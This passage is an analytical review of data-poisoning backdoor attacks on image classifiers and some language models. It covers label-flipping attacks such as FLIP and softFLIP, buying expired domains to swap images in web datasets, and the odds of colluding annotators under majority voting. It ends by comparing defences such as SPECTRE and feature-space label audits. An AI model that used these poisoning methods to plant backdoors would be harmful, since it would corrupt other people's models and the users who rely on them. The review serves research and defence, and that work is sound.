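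An annotator who cannot alter the images therefore needs several times as many label changes as the roughly 75 altered images Turner and colleagues needed for the ordinary recipe, but the attack can be just as successful. With the patch as the trigger, 300 label changes were enough for 95% success, while 1,500 gave only 30% with the three pixels. Attackers who control the images can succeed with tiny triggers, as Gu and colleagues did with one bright pixel on handwritten digits. There may be no combination of directions from ordinary images that imitates such a small and specific pattern, though Jha and colleagues did not test this.

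Average clean accuracy understates the damage to the source class. When Xu and colleagues ran FLIP with one source class, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.7 points, but accuracy on the source class fell by 13.3 points. Because CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, the source class's loss lowered the average by 1.33 points, more than three quarters of the total drop.

On harder datasets, the stripes needed more label changes. For CIFAR-100, Jha and colleagues used broad classes of 2,500 images each, and success on a ResNet-32 was 45.4% with 500 changes, 82.2% with 1,000 and 95.2% with 1,500. Tiny-ImageNet behaved differently. Success in making a ResNet-18 classify tarantulas as alligators reached 56.0% with 500 changes and was still only 57.0% with 1,500. (For 1,000 changes, the paper gives 56.0% in one table and 51.8% in another.)

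The plateau probably occurs because Tiny-ImageNet has only 500 training images of tarantulas, so beyond 500 changes the annotator must relabel images from other classes. Average clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but this is weak evidence that the attack was hard to notice, because with 200 classes a network could get every tarantula wrong and lose only half a point.

### Random label changes as a comparison

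Relabelling a quarter of all trucks as deer would make a network worse at recognising trucks however those trucks were chosen, so some of FLIP's success might have nothing to do with the stripes. Jha and colleagues compared FLIP with two simpler methods. One relabels random trucks, which is equivalent to the multi-label attack of Chen and colleagues when each image has a single label. The other relabels the trucks that most resemble the stripes, as measured by the inner product of each image with the trigger (multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the results).

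| Changed labels | FLIP | Trucks most like the stripes | Random trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87.2% | 9.2% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 17.9% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| 2,500 | not reported | 51.3% | 42.9% |
| 5,000 | not reported | 94.8% | 94.9% |

In the last row, the annotator has relabelled every truck in the training set, so the network classifies trucks as deer with or without stripes, which is not really a backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by more than nine points, close to the ten points that one class contributes. The stripes must account for most of FLIP's 99.4% with 1,000 changes, because clean accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, or 170 test images. Even if every extra error was on a truck, only 17% of the test trucks would be affected.

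The inner-product method did barely better than chance selection at most budgets, so FLIP is not just finding trucks that happen to look striped.

The gap is clearer in a harder test, where the stripes had to work on images from every class except deer. FLIP reached 95.6% with 1,500 label changes. The inner-product method needed 20,000 changes, or 40% of all labels, to reach 91.1%, and clean accuracy fell to 56.5%.

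### Whether the annotator must know the network

In all the results above, the annotator trained experts with the victim's architecture on the victim's own images. Jha and colleagues also tried experts with a different architecture from the victim's, and report that the attack still works well. The table shows the attack's success with the stripe trigger on CIFAR-10.

| Annotator's expert | Victim | 500 changes | 1,000 changes | 1,500 changes |
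|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-32 | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 | 74.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 49.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | 60.0% | 86.9% | 98.0% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-19 | 21.4% | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-32 | VGG-19 | 23.1% | 47.5% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-32 | Pretrained vision transformer | 14.5% | 31.1% | 40.2% |
| VGG-19 | Pretrained vision transformer | 16.7% | 30.2% | 30.7% |

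Knowing the victim model's architecture did not always help the annotator. Against a ResNet-18, labels made with a ResNet-32 worked better than labels made with a ResNet-18. The best result against the ResNet-18, 99.2% with 1,000 label changes, came when the annotator had guessed both the architecture and the optimiser wrongly. VGG-19 was hard to attack even when the annotator knew the architecture, so the weak results against it are little evidence that not knowing the architecture weakens the attack.

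Jha and colleagues conclude that the right label changes depend more on the images and the trigger than on the details of training. They also write that the 98.0% on a ResNet-18 came with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but in their results clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.8%.

The vision transformer is a more extreme mismatch. It was also pretrained on ImageNet, and the trainer adjusted only its last layer, so the changed labels could not affect the features it extracts. The 40% success rate is more than one would expect mislabelled trucks alone to produce by accident, but nobody reported the random baseline for this victim. The result also doesn't show whether the attack would work on a transformer trained from scratch.

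Xu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They call FLIP highly sensitive to the victim's architecture and impractical for that reason. In their tests it succeeded 86.3% of the time on a PreActResNet-18, which was the same as the expert or closely related to it, and about 5% of the time on two other networks. They describe it as failing on every architecture unlike the expert's. (Their text names a PreActResNet-34 as the expert, while a table caption names a PreActResNet-18.)

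The two groups ran different experiments:

| | Jha and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images to misclassify | Trucks | All classes except the target |
| Target class | Deer | Airplane |
| Changed labels | Up to 3% of the training set | 3% of the training set |
| Training of the victim | Same procedure as the expert, or a different optimiser | The procedure in BackdoorBench, a public framework for comparing attacks |
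| Success on a matching or similar victim | 99.8% (ResNet-32) | 86.3% |
| Success on VGG-19 with a different expert | 63.0% | Counted as a failure |

Attacking all classes is harder, but this alone probably does not explain the disagreement. When the architectures matched, Jha and colleagues' attack lost only about four points in moving from trucks to all classes, with 1,500 label changes in both cases. They never attacked all classes with a mismatched architecture, so the two difficulties might make each other worse.

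The training procedure may also explain the difference in results. Even on a matching or similar victim, Xu and colleagues got about nine points less than Jha and colleagues did with all classes as the source. Labels that imitate a training run could be sensitive to differences in that run that a change of optimiser does not capture. Each group also had some reason to want the result it got, since Jha and colleagues were presenting FLIP and Xu and colleagues were using it as a rival to GCB.

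Running the truck attack in BackdoorBench, or the all-class attack on Jha and colleagues' mismatched networks, would do much to settle the matter. For now, the evidence shows that FLIP can work on an unfamiliar network, but not that an annotator could rely on it. GCB looks like the safer choice for an annotator who knows nothing about the victim, because it exceeded 90% on every architecture Xu and colleagues tried.

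Xu and colleagues also report that FLIP failed on MNIST, German traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. They suggest that MNIST's simple grey digits vary too little to build up a striped trigger from clean images. This fits the mechanism, since the labels can only combine directions that ordinary images supply.

### Whether the annotator must see the data

The two groups agree more about access to the training images than their wording implies. Jha and colleagues call FLIP robust to partial knowledge. They gave the annotator a random part of CIFAR-10 and trained the victim model on the whole set. The last row of the table repeats the random baseline for comparison.

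| Share of the images the annotator sees | 500 changes | 1,000 changes | 1,500 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| 60% | 68.4% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| 40% | 45.2% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 21.8% |
| 100%, random trucks relabelled | 7.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% |

It is fair to call FLIP "robust" when the annotator sees at least 60% of the images. At 20%, FLIP did no better with 1,000 or 1,500 changes than relabelling random trucks from the full set, so the optimisation no longer helped. This may be partly because a fifth of CIFAR-10 contains only about 1,000 trucks, fewer than the 1,297 that FLIP relabelled when it could choose from all 5,000.

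Xu and colleagues reduced the attacker's access to 10% of the images and measured success rates of 20.4% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on CIFAR-100. These low rates are unsurprising given Jha and colleagues' results at 20%, although the setups differ too much for an exact comparison. GCB had much higher success rates with the same access.

This weakness matters more for crowdsourcing than the dispute over architectures does. An annotator can guess that the trainer will use some common network, but a single worker on a large labelling project cannot see most of the images. Jha and colleagues therefore describe the attackers as a group of colluding workers.

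### A replication in 2026

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* is mainly a study of how trainers can audit flipped labels, but Dey and Islam first had to reproduce the attack. In October 2026 they reported these results for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, with 1,500 changed labels in both attacks:

| Setting | Published clean accuracy | Clean accuracy in the replication | Published success | Success in the replication |
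|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 92.38% | 92.57% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Stripes | 89.87% | 89.47% | 99.8% | 99.73% |
| Corner patch | 89.91% | 89.94% | 99.9% | 32.4% |

The result for the stripes, averaged over three training runs, agrees closely with the original. However, Dey and Islam used label changes that Jha and colleagues had released, so this row confirms the labels' effect on a new network but does not show that someone else can produce them.

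Three further attacks are better evidence that FLIP's success does not depend on choosing trucks and deer, because Dey and Islam generated the labels themselves with the same pipeline. The success rates were 99.4% for cars classified as trucks, 94.7% for dogs as cats, and 94.4% for cats as dogs. A network trained on correct labels already classified 6.1% of the striped dogs as cats, so a small part of the 94.7% is ordinary confusion.

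The corner patch is the exception, as the attack failed on two thirds of the trucks. Clean accuracy matched the published figure almost exactly, which suggests that the training was sound. Dey and Islam point out that they put the patch in one corner, while the published result used all four. A network that has learned to respond to four patches might well react weakly to one. They did not repeat the test with four patches, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and the failure rate comes from a single run. They draw no conclusions from it and use only the stripes in the rest of their work.

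The replication leaves the dispute over transfer where it was, because Dey and Islam used a ResNet-32 for both the experts and the victims.

### A teacher model as the annotator

Labels can also come from a neural network. In knowledge distillation, a trainer runs their own images through an existing network, the teacher, and trains a new, often smaller network, the student, to give the same outputs. Whoever supplies the teacher therefore acts as an annotator. Unlike a crowdsourcing worker, an attacker in this role can give soft labels, such as 70% "truck" and 30% "deer", and doesn't have to round each one to a single class.

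Distillation does not pass an ordinary backdoor from teacher to student. Jha and colleagues trained a teacher with the stamp-and-relabel method, and it classified 99.9% of striped trucks as deer. The student they distilled from it misclassified only 0.2% of them this way and had a clean accuracy of 94.4%. The trainer's images contain no stripes, and a backdoored teacher labels such images much as a clean teacher would, so its labels carry almost no information about the trigger. Several researchers had proposed distillation as a defence for this reason.

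In Jha and colleagues' second method, softFLIP, the attacker supplies the soft labels that FLIP optimises, without the final rounding. The attacker mixes each soft label with the true label to limit the damage to clean accuracy. The table shows how the mix affects student models when the attacker aims to implant the striped trigger.

| Weight on the true label | ResNet-32, clean accuracy | ResNet-32, success | ResNet-18, clean accuracy | ResNet-18, success |
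|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 100% | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.6 | 90.5% | 99.9% | 93.3% | 95.6% |
| 0.8 | 91.0% | 99.0% | 93.7% | 86.1% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 25.3% | 93.9% | 33.6% |

Soft labels give the attacker a better trade-off between attack success and clean accuracy than changed labels do. On a ResNet-18, softFLIP succeeded 86.1% of the time at 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 49.0% at 93.6% for FLIP. The three-pixel trigger remained difficult, with a success rate of at most 44.5% on a ResNet-32.

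It is unclear how suspicious these labels would look. According to the paper's main description, a weight of 0.8 on the true label leaves at most 0.2 for any wrong class, so the correct class would still have the largest weight in every label, and rounding would restore the true labels. But when Jha and colleagues rounded the mixed labels, the attack on a ResNet-32 still succeeded 99.0% of the time. The experiments must have mixed the labels in some other way, perhaps by combining raw scores instead of probabilities, as an appendix suggests.

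Jha and colleagues also skipped a step that a real attacker would face, because they optimised labels for particular images and trained the student directly on those labels. An attacker who shares a teacher network would have to build one that outputs those labels when the trainer runs the images through it, and would need to know most of the images beforehand. This seems most plausible when the trainer distils on a public dataset. A company that keeps its teacher on its own servers and answers requests would have less to build, since it could return a stored label for any image it recognised.

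## Observation and surveys: how often attackers have this access, and what it costs

In every experiment described so far, the researchers gave the attacker some of the training data or labels. A real attacker has to get that access first. The claim that annotators and data providers are a practical threat depends on four premises:

1. More people can reach a trainer's data or labels than can reach the training itself.
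2. The attacker does not need to know the victim's model.
3. The attacker has to alter only a small amount of data.
4. The trainer is unlikely to notice.

The experiments mostly tested how much attackers need to know and how much data they must alter. Evidence on how often attackers have access, and what it costs, comes from surveys of companies, audits of public datasets and a study of expired web addresses. An attack works only if every condition it depends on holds for the same victim at the same time.

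### How open training data is

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about who could access their data and models. 71.6% said their training data was not accessible, and 6.6% said third parties could access it. A backdoor attacker usually needs both to access the training data and to submit inputs to the finished model, and only 4.7% of respondents, or about 13 people, let third parties do both.

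These answers provide little support for the premise about access. Slightly more participants (7.7%) said that their model was publicly available. Almost half (48.1%) fine-tuned a model from a third party, meaning that they trained it further on their own data. At those companies, an outsider had already done part of the training and could have planted a backdoor. However, few attackers can supply a model that companies want to use, while almost anyone can put a photograph on a website.

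An attacker without direct access could still alter public data before a company collects it. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, at least 42% took 1% or more of it from public sources, and 17% took more than half. Companies with more AI experience tended to use less public data, though the correlation was weak (−0.24).

The survey is limited as evidence about image classifiers because it covered all kinds of AI, and about half of the participants worked with examples of at most 1,000 features, far fewer than a photograph has pixels. Grosse and colleagues also didn't ask separately about annotators, so the survey doesn't show how many companies send images to outside labellers. For language models, *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that developers guard their training data carefully and that few papers explain how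 an attacker would get to it.

### Buying part of a web dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found a cheap way to tamper with large image datasets. Many of these datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, and trainers download the pictures themselves. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the trainer sees a different picture from the one the dataset's maintainer saw.

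In each of the ten datasets studied, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images for under $60 a year, at 2023 prices. The table shows what $1,000 would buy in some of them. The image counts are calculated from the reported percentages, which are lower limits.

| Dataset | Images listed | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Number of images | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
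| PubFig | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 | 15 or more |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 | 7 or more |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 0.17% | 4,400 | 3 or more |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 or more |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 or more |

The three face collections are the most relevant to ordinary classifiers because they label each picture with one person's name. The other two collections match pictures with captions and are mostly used for models like CLIP.

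The buyer of a domain controls the picture but not its label, yet can do more than a clean-label attacker. Because the label was fixed before the purchase, the buyer can find an address labelled with one person's name and put a stranger's face there, with a trigger. This produces a dirty-label example without access to the labels, and it avoids any check the maintainer made when compiling the list. However, the buyer can use only the labels attached to domains that are for sale, which may rule out a particular target class.

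Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP model on the modified copy. In 60% of trials, the model assigned one particular picture to the class they had chosen. The attack had no trigger and affected only that picture, so it was not a backdoor, but it shows that an attacker can do damage without changing captions.

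Carlini and colleagues also bought several domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, returning an error message instead of pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that the work of finding addresses, buying domains and preparing material would probably outweigh the benefits. His objection mainly concerns attackers' motive rather than their ability, since the researchers had already found and bought suitable domains.

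The maintainers of six of the datasets have since responded by publishing cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each file that no longer match if the file changes. A trainer who checks them is safe from this attack but loses a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them. Trainers may also skip the check. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

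Organisations still publish image datasets as lists of web addresses. LAION, the organisation behind several of these datasets, withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the replacement contains about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, and LAION removed 2,236 links by comparing the list with records of known illegal material. That comparison would not detect a backdoor trigger. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes CommonPool, another large dataset made up of addresses instead of images.

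In the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand tell organisations not to assume that web-scale datasets are free of malicious content. They recommend hashes, records of where data came from, and formal certification by suppliers. The guidance also covers the purchase of expired domains, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*.

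### What attackers can guess about the model

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, three quarters of participants said their model was not accessible. An attack that requires the victim's weights would therefore have few targets, but some attacks work without them.

Because trainers often fine-tune popular public models, a real attacker may know more than the black-box experiments assume. An attacker who correctly guesses the starting model knows much of the architecture and many of the initial weights. This could make attacks that depend on knowing the network feasible again, such as the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues.

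Training settings are harder to guess, and they affect how much data an attacker must alter. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) searched for settings that make backdoors harder to learn and found some that increased resistance three- to fivefold with little loss of accuracy. So an attacker who doesn't know the settings may still succeed, but will find it hard to tell whether 100 altered images are enough or 500 are needed.

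### What each extra image costs

Grosse and colleagues criticised researchers for assuming that attackers control too much of the training data. They cited *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), a survey of more than 100 poisoning papers, which found that the attacks in 20 of 32 backdoor papers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few companies took a share in that range from public sources, and an attacker would control only part of it. The criticism applies less to newer attacks, many of which alter well under 1% of the training set.

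Altering even a small share of the training images can be a lot of work if each one takes effort. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that when data comes from many users, an attacker's effort is roughly proportional to the amount of data altered, because websites moderate uploads and data collectors may limit how much they take from each source. If a collector accepted five pictures per account, the 20 altered images in the main *Checkerboard* experiment would require four accounts, while the 500 that Souri and colleagues used would require 100, all of which would have to escape moderation.

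Expired domains avoid this problem because buying one can give an attacker many pictures. Quotas also do little against a dishonest user of a face-recognition system, because that user is supposed to supply all the photographs of their own face.

### Honest mistakes as cover

An attacker's false labels are easier to overlook in a dataset that already has many wrong ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Later audits of ImageNet found more errors. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled its validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, so a single label could be correct but incomplete.

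Error rates are higher still in collections of images that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the images in one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label. On a sample where 32% of the labels were wrong, the two judges in that audit flagged 17% of the images and caught only 40% of the errors.

The earlier calculations of a reviewer's chance of seeing at least one false label therefore overstate how easily a trainer would become suspicious. The table is for a class of 5,000 images in which 3.3% of labels are honest mistakes. It shows how many wrong labels a reviewer would expect among 100 random images with that class's label after an annotator has added some false ones.

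| False labels added to the class | Wrong labels expected in a sample of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 45 (GCB's smallest attack on CIFAR-10) | 4 |
| 225 (a larger GCB attack) | 7 or 8 |
| 1,200 (about as many as FLIP added to "deer" in one run) | 22 |

Nobody could tell the 45 false labels from ordinary error by counting wrong labels. An honestly labeled class would have seven or more wrong labels in about one in 20 checks, so the larger GCB attack might prompt a second look, and FLIP's 1,200 false labels would be obvious.

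The kind of labelling mistake also matters. Some of ImageNet's errors involve things that few people can tell apart, such as two species of desert snake, but a truck labelled "deer" is hard to explain as confusion. The published error rates also come mostly from test sets, and the rates in training sets may be higher or lower. An average over ten datasets is also a poor guide to any one of them.

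### How trainers check labels

Labelling projects often collect several labels for each image and use the most common one. Volkov and colleagues note that this reduces random errors but does not correct biases that annotators share. Annotators who agree on false labels are an extreme case of shared bias.

Suppose three people label each image, the majority decides, and a fraction $p$ of all labels comes from colluders. If the platform assigns images at random, the colluders decide an image when they supply at least two of its three labels. The probability is

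$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

With $p = 0.1$ this gives $3(0.1)^2 - 2(0.1)^3 = 0.028$, or 2.8% of the images. In a training set of 50,000, the colluders would decide about 1,400 labels.

| Share of labels from colluders | Images they decide, one label each | Images they decide, majority of three | Decided among 1,000 images chosen in advance, majority of three | Images at least one of them sees, three labels each |
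|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 15 | 0.3 | 1,485 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 363 | 7 | 7,131 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1,400 | 28 | 13,550 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 5,200 | 104 | 24,400 |

The colluders' 1,400 labels are more than the 1,000 or so that FLIP needed, and GCB needed far fewer. But colluders are assigned images at random, whereas the annotator in the main experiments could pick any images in the dataset. If colluders had chosen the best 1,000 images in advance, they would decide the labels of only about 28 of them.

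The colluders could instead choose the best images to relabel from those they do decide. This looks hopeless for FLIP, because only about 140 of the 1,400 images would be trucks, and FLIP relabelled nearly 1,300 trucks in one of its successful runs. GCB is more likely to work, because it still succeeded when the annotator saw only a tenth of CIFAR-10. However, that annotator could relabel any of 5,000 images, more than three times as many as the colluders decide. Nobody seems to have tested either attack under majority voting.

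Voting also makes the false labels easier to detect, because on 1,350 of the 1,400 images an honest annotator would have disagreed with the two colluders. If the trainer sent every split vote to a reliable expert, only about 50 false labels would get through. But honest annotators also disagree often, so checking every split vote could be expensive. The colluders would also have to compare their assignments before voting. On another 12,150 images, only one of the three labels would be theirs, and a false label there would be outvoted and make the annotator look unreliable.

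The calculation depends on random assignment, which some projects avoid. Volkov and colleagues gave each of their seven trained annotators groups of related classes so that they would learn to tell similar classes apart. A dishonest member of such a team could control nearly all the labels in a class. But Volkov and colleagues reviewed the work continuously, using control sets (batches of images for checking each annotator) and a supervised group chat.

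Checks of this kind are better at finding careless workers than workers who cheat rarely. On a control set of 200 images, an honest annotator with a 3.3% error rate would make six or seven errors, and one who also deliberately mislabels 0.5% of images would make about one more.

Little public information exists on whether companies check for deliberate sabotage by image annotators. The closest recent evidence concerns text. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. People Matters' *OpenAI fires contractors for using AI to train AI models* adds that reviewers watched for repetitive phrasing and unusual punctuation. So some companies do inspect contributors' work and remove people, but these reviewers were looking for shortcuts, and a false image label would have none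 of the signs they watched for.

Majority voting does nothing against a clean-label data provider, whose labels are already correct.

### Showing the trigger to the finished model

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 39.5% of participants said third parties could query their model, and 48.1% said they could not. A camera in a public place might be easier to reach than these figures imply, since anyone can walk past it wearing a trigger such as sunglasses.

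Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that an attacker who can alter the image at test time may not need a backdoor, because adversarial patches and similar changes can fool an unpoisoned model. Some of these changes work without access to the victim's model. They therefore consider poisoning the training data wasted effort when the trigger is large.

The argument is strongest against attacks that change much of the test image, such as GCB and blended patterns. It is weaker against very small triggers and everyday objects such as glasses, which would attract no attention. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that universal adversarial changes, which work on any image, need to be much larger.

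### Why a trainer might choose poisoned data

An attacker who can't tamper with an existing dataset could publish a new one and hope that people use it. Wu, Hong and colleagues studied how to make such a dataset attractive in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). Developers want high scores on public tests, so the attacker supplies training data that raises those scores and also contains a backdoor.

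In the scenario closest to an ordinary data provider, the attacker poisons only the training data and leaves the test unchanged. With 2% to 10% of the supplied examples altered, two small language models scored 2 to 37 points higher on three text tasks, and the backdoor succeeded on 92% to 100% of triggered inputs. For two of the tasks, Wu and colleagues measured the gain against a model with no extra training. Much of that gain probably came from the unaltered examples, so the result shows that poisoned data can still be useful, not that the poison itself improves scores.

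The same incentive could apply to images. A supplier whose photographs improve a classifier would more easily find trainers to use them. But Wu and colleagues tested only text and left models that handle images to future work. They also say they have not shown that developers would adopt the data.

### Recorded attacks

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented backdoor attack on a deployed image classifier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that there were no publicly known backdoor attacks on any production model.

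Some sources report that poisoning already happens, but the word also covers attempts to make a model less accurate. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) states that several sources confirm its use in practice, and Grosse and colleagues mention cases from an earlier industry survey. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes protesters in 2026 who tried to spoil the data that AI companies collect, including artists who altered their pictures with a tool called Nightshade. The artists wanted to damage image generators, not to plant a backdoor in a classifier, but their actions show that some people are willing to alter images and put them where trainers will find them.

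*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, ten of which named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most. Only two named adversarial examples. The study suggests that Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages, may partly explain the concern about poisoning. The interviews are evidence of that concern, but they don't measure how often attacks occur.

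Of 25 organisations that answered another question in the same study, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. A company without such tools might never discover a backdoor, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that no attacks have happened.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of split-view poisoning by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in CC-3M, but that domain's new owner was a reseller who answered every image request with an advertisement.

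## Tests of defences against altered labels and altered images

A trainer can defend against backdoors by removing suspicious examples before training, changing how the network trains, or repairing the finished network. Which defences work depends on what the attacker altered. A malicious annotator puts wrong labels on ordinary images, so the trainer can look for labelling mistakes but not for an added trigger. A clean-label data provider adds a trigger to images whose labels are correct, so checking the labels won't reveal the attack.

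### Looking for false labels inside the model that learned them

Many defences begin by training a network on the suspect data. The defender then records the features of each training image, a list of numbers $h_i$ from the network's last hidden layer, and looks within each class for images whose features differ from the rest.

Activation clustering sorts the images of a class into two groups with similar features, and the defender treats the smaller group as poisoned. Spectral signatures use the direction $v$ along which the features of a class vary most. Each image gets a score for its distance from the class average $\bar h$ along that direction:

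$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores, assuming that altered images cause much of the variation. But altered images also distort the average and the measured variation. SPECTRE therefore estimates both with methods that resist outliers, then rescales the features so that clean images vary about equally in every direction. A small group of altered images should then stand out more.

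False labels create a further problem for all three methods, because the defender is looking for them with a network that has learned to treat them as correct. The network can lower its loss on a truck labelled "deer" only by moving that truck towards the deer in feature space. Jha and colleagues observed this while training a network on labels from FLIP, a method that picks label changes to implant a given trigger.

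### One neighbour test, four sets of features

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam measured how much this matters. They used FLIP to change 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, 3% of the total, and checked every label against the image's $k = 20$ nearest neighbours in feature space:

$$d(i) = \frac{\text{neighbours of image } i \text{ with a different label}}{k}$$

A truck labelled "deer" scores 0.95 if 19 of its 20 neighbours are labelled "truck" and the other is labelled "deer". Dey and Islam kept this test fixed and changed only the network that supplied the features. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance.

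When the attack aimed to make the network classify dogs as cats, the test scored 0.546 on the poisoned network's features. It scored 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public encoder trained on unlabelled images and not retrained on the suspect data. As a control, Dey and Islam trained the victim's architecture on correct labels, and the test scored 0.995 on its features. Networks that learn from labels can therefore provide excellent features for the test, as long as they don't learn from the false labels. The control is not a usable defence because a trainer who already had correct labels would not need the test.

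They also tried a second test, which compares each image with the average features of every class. If $f_i$ is the feature list of image $i$, $y_i$ its current label and $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$, the score is

$$p(i) = \max_c\, (f_i \cdot \mu_c) - f_i \cdot \mu_{y_i}$$

The score is zero when an image fits its own class best and grows as another class fits better. Because false labels distort the class averages, the version in the table drops the 20% of images in each class that are furthest from the average, then recomputes it. The figures are average precision, which depends mostly on how many of the top-ranked images have false labels. Random ranking would give about 0.03.

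| Source of the features | Neighbour test, truck to deer | Neighbour test, dog to cat | Class-average test, truck to deer | Class-average test, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the false labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Small DINOv2 encoder | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Large DINOv2 encoder | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Network trained on correct labels (control) | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

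Dey and Islam conclude that the outcome depends on the feature space and not on the choice of test. Their claim about the feature space is well supported, since neither test works on the poisoned network. But the choice of test also mattered for trucks and deer, where moving the neighbour test to the small encoder gained 0.35 and switching to the class-average test on that encoder gained another 0.37.

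The conclusion also doesn't extend to methods that ignore how well an image fits its label. Within the "cat" class, activation clustering scored an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned network but only 0.122 on DINOv2. Dey and Islam say this is because the poisoned network has learned the trigger and DINOv2 has not, which is odd because no training image contains the trigger. A score so far below chance also suggests that DINOv2's two groups did separate dogs from cats, but that the method flagged the wrong group. It flags the smaller group, and the two were almost equal in size, so size was a poor guide to which one held the dogs.

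A trainer could instead look for images on which the trained network has a high loss, which doesn't require the encoder. This did better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.893 for trucks and 0.757 for dogs, but catching 90% of the false labels meant deleting 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck case and 29,393 in the dog case.

### What deletion costs and what it leaves behind

To test whether removing the highest-ranked images made the network safer, Dey and Islam deleted them, retrained the ResNet-32 and measured the attack again, averaging over three runs. They compared their class-average audit, using the small encoder, with SPECTRE, which Jha and colleagues had recommended as a defence against FLIP after testing three options.

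| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class-average audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class-average audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

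SPECTRE stops the truck attack, as Jha and colleagues had found, but only by deleting 20% of the images in every class. The audit deletes about 6% of the dataset and brings clean accuracy close to the 92.6% of a network trained on correct labels. To catch 90% of the false truck labels, SPECTRE would also delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, activation clustering 8,630, spectral signatures 11,145 and the audit 69.

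The comparison is less one-sided for dogs and cats. SPECTRE wastes most of its deletions because it isn't given the attacker's target class. When Dey and Islam supplied the class, SPECTRE caught 83% of the false labels and deleted 1,739 good images. The audit had to delete 2,082 good images to catch 90%, and with a threshold that a real trainer could set, it caught only 67.7%.

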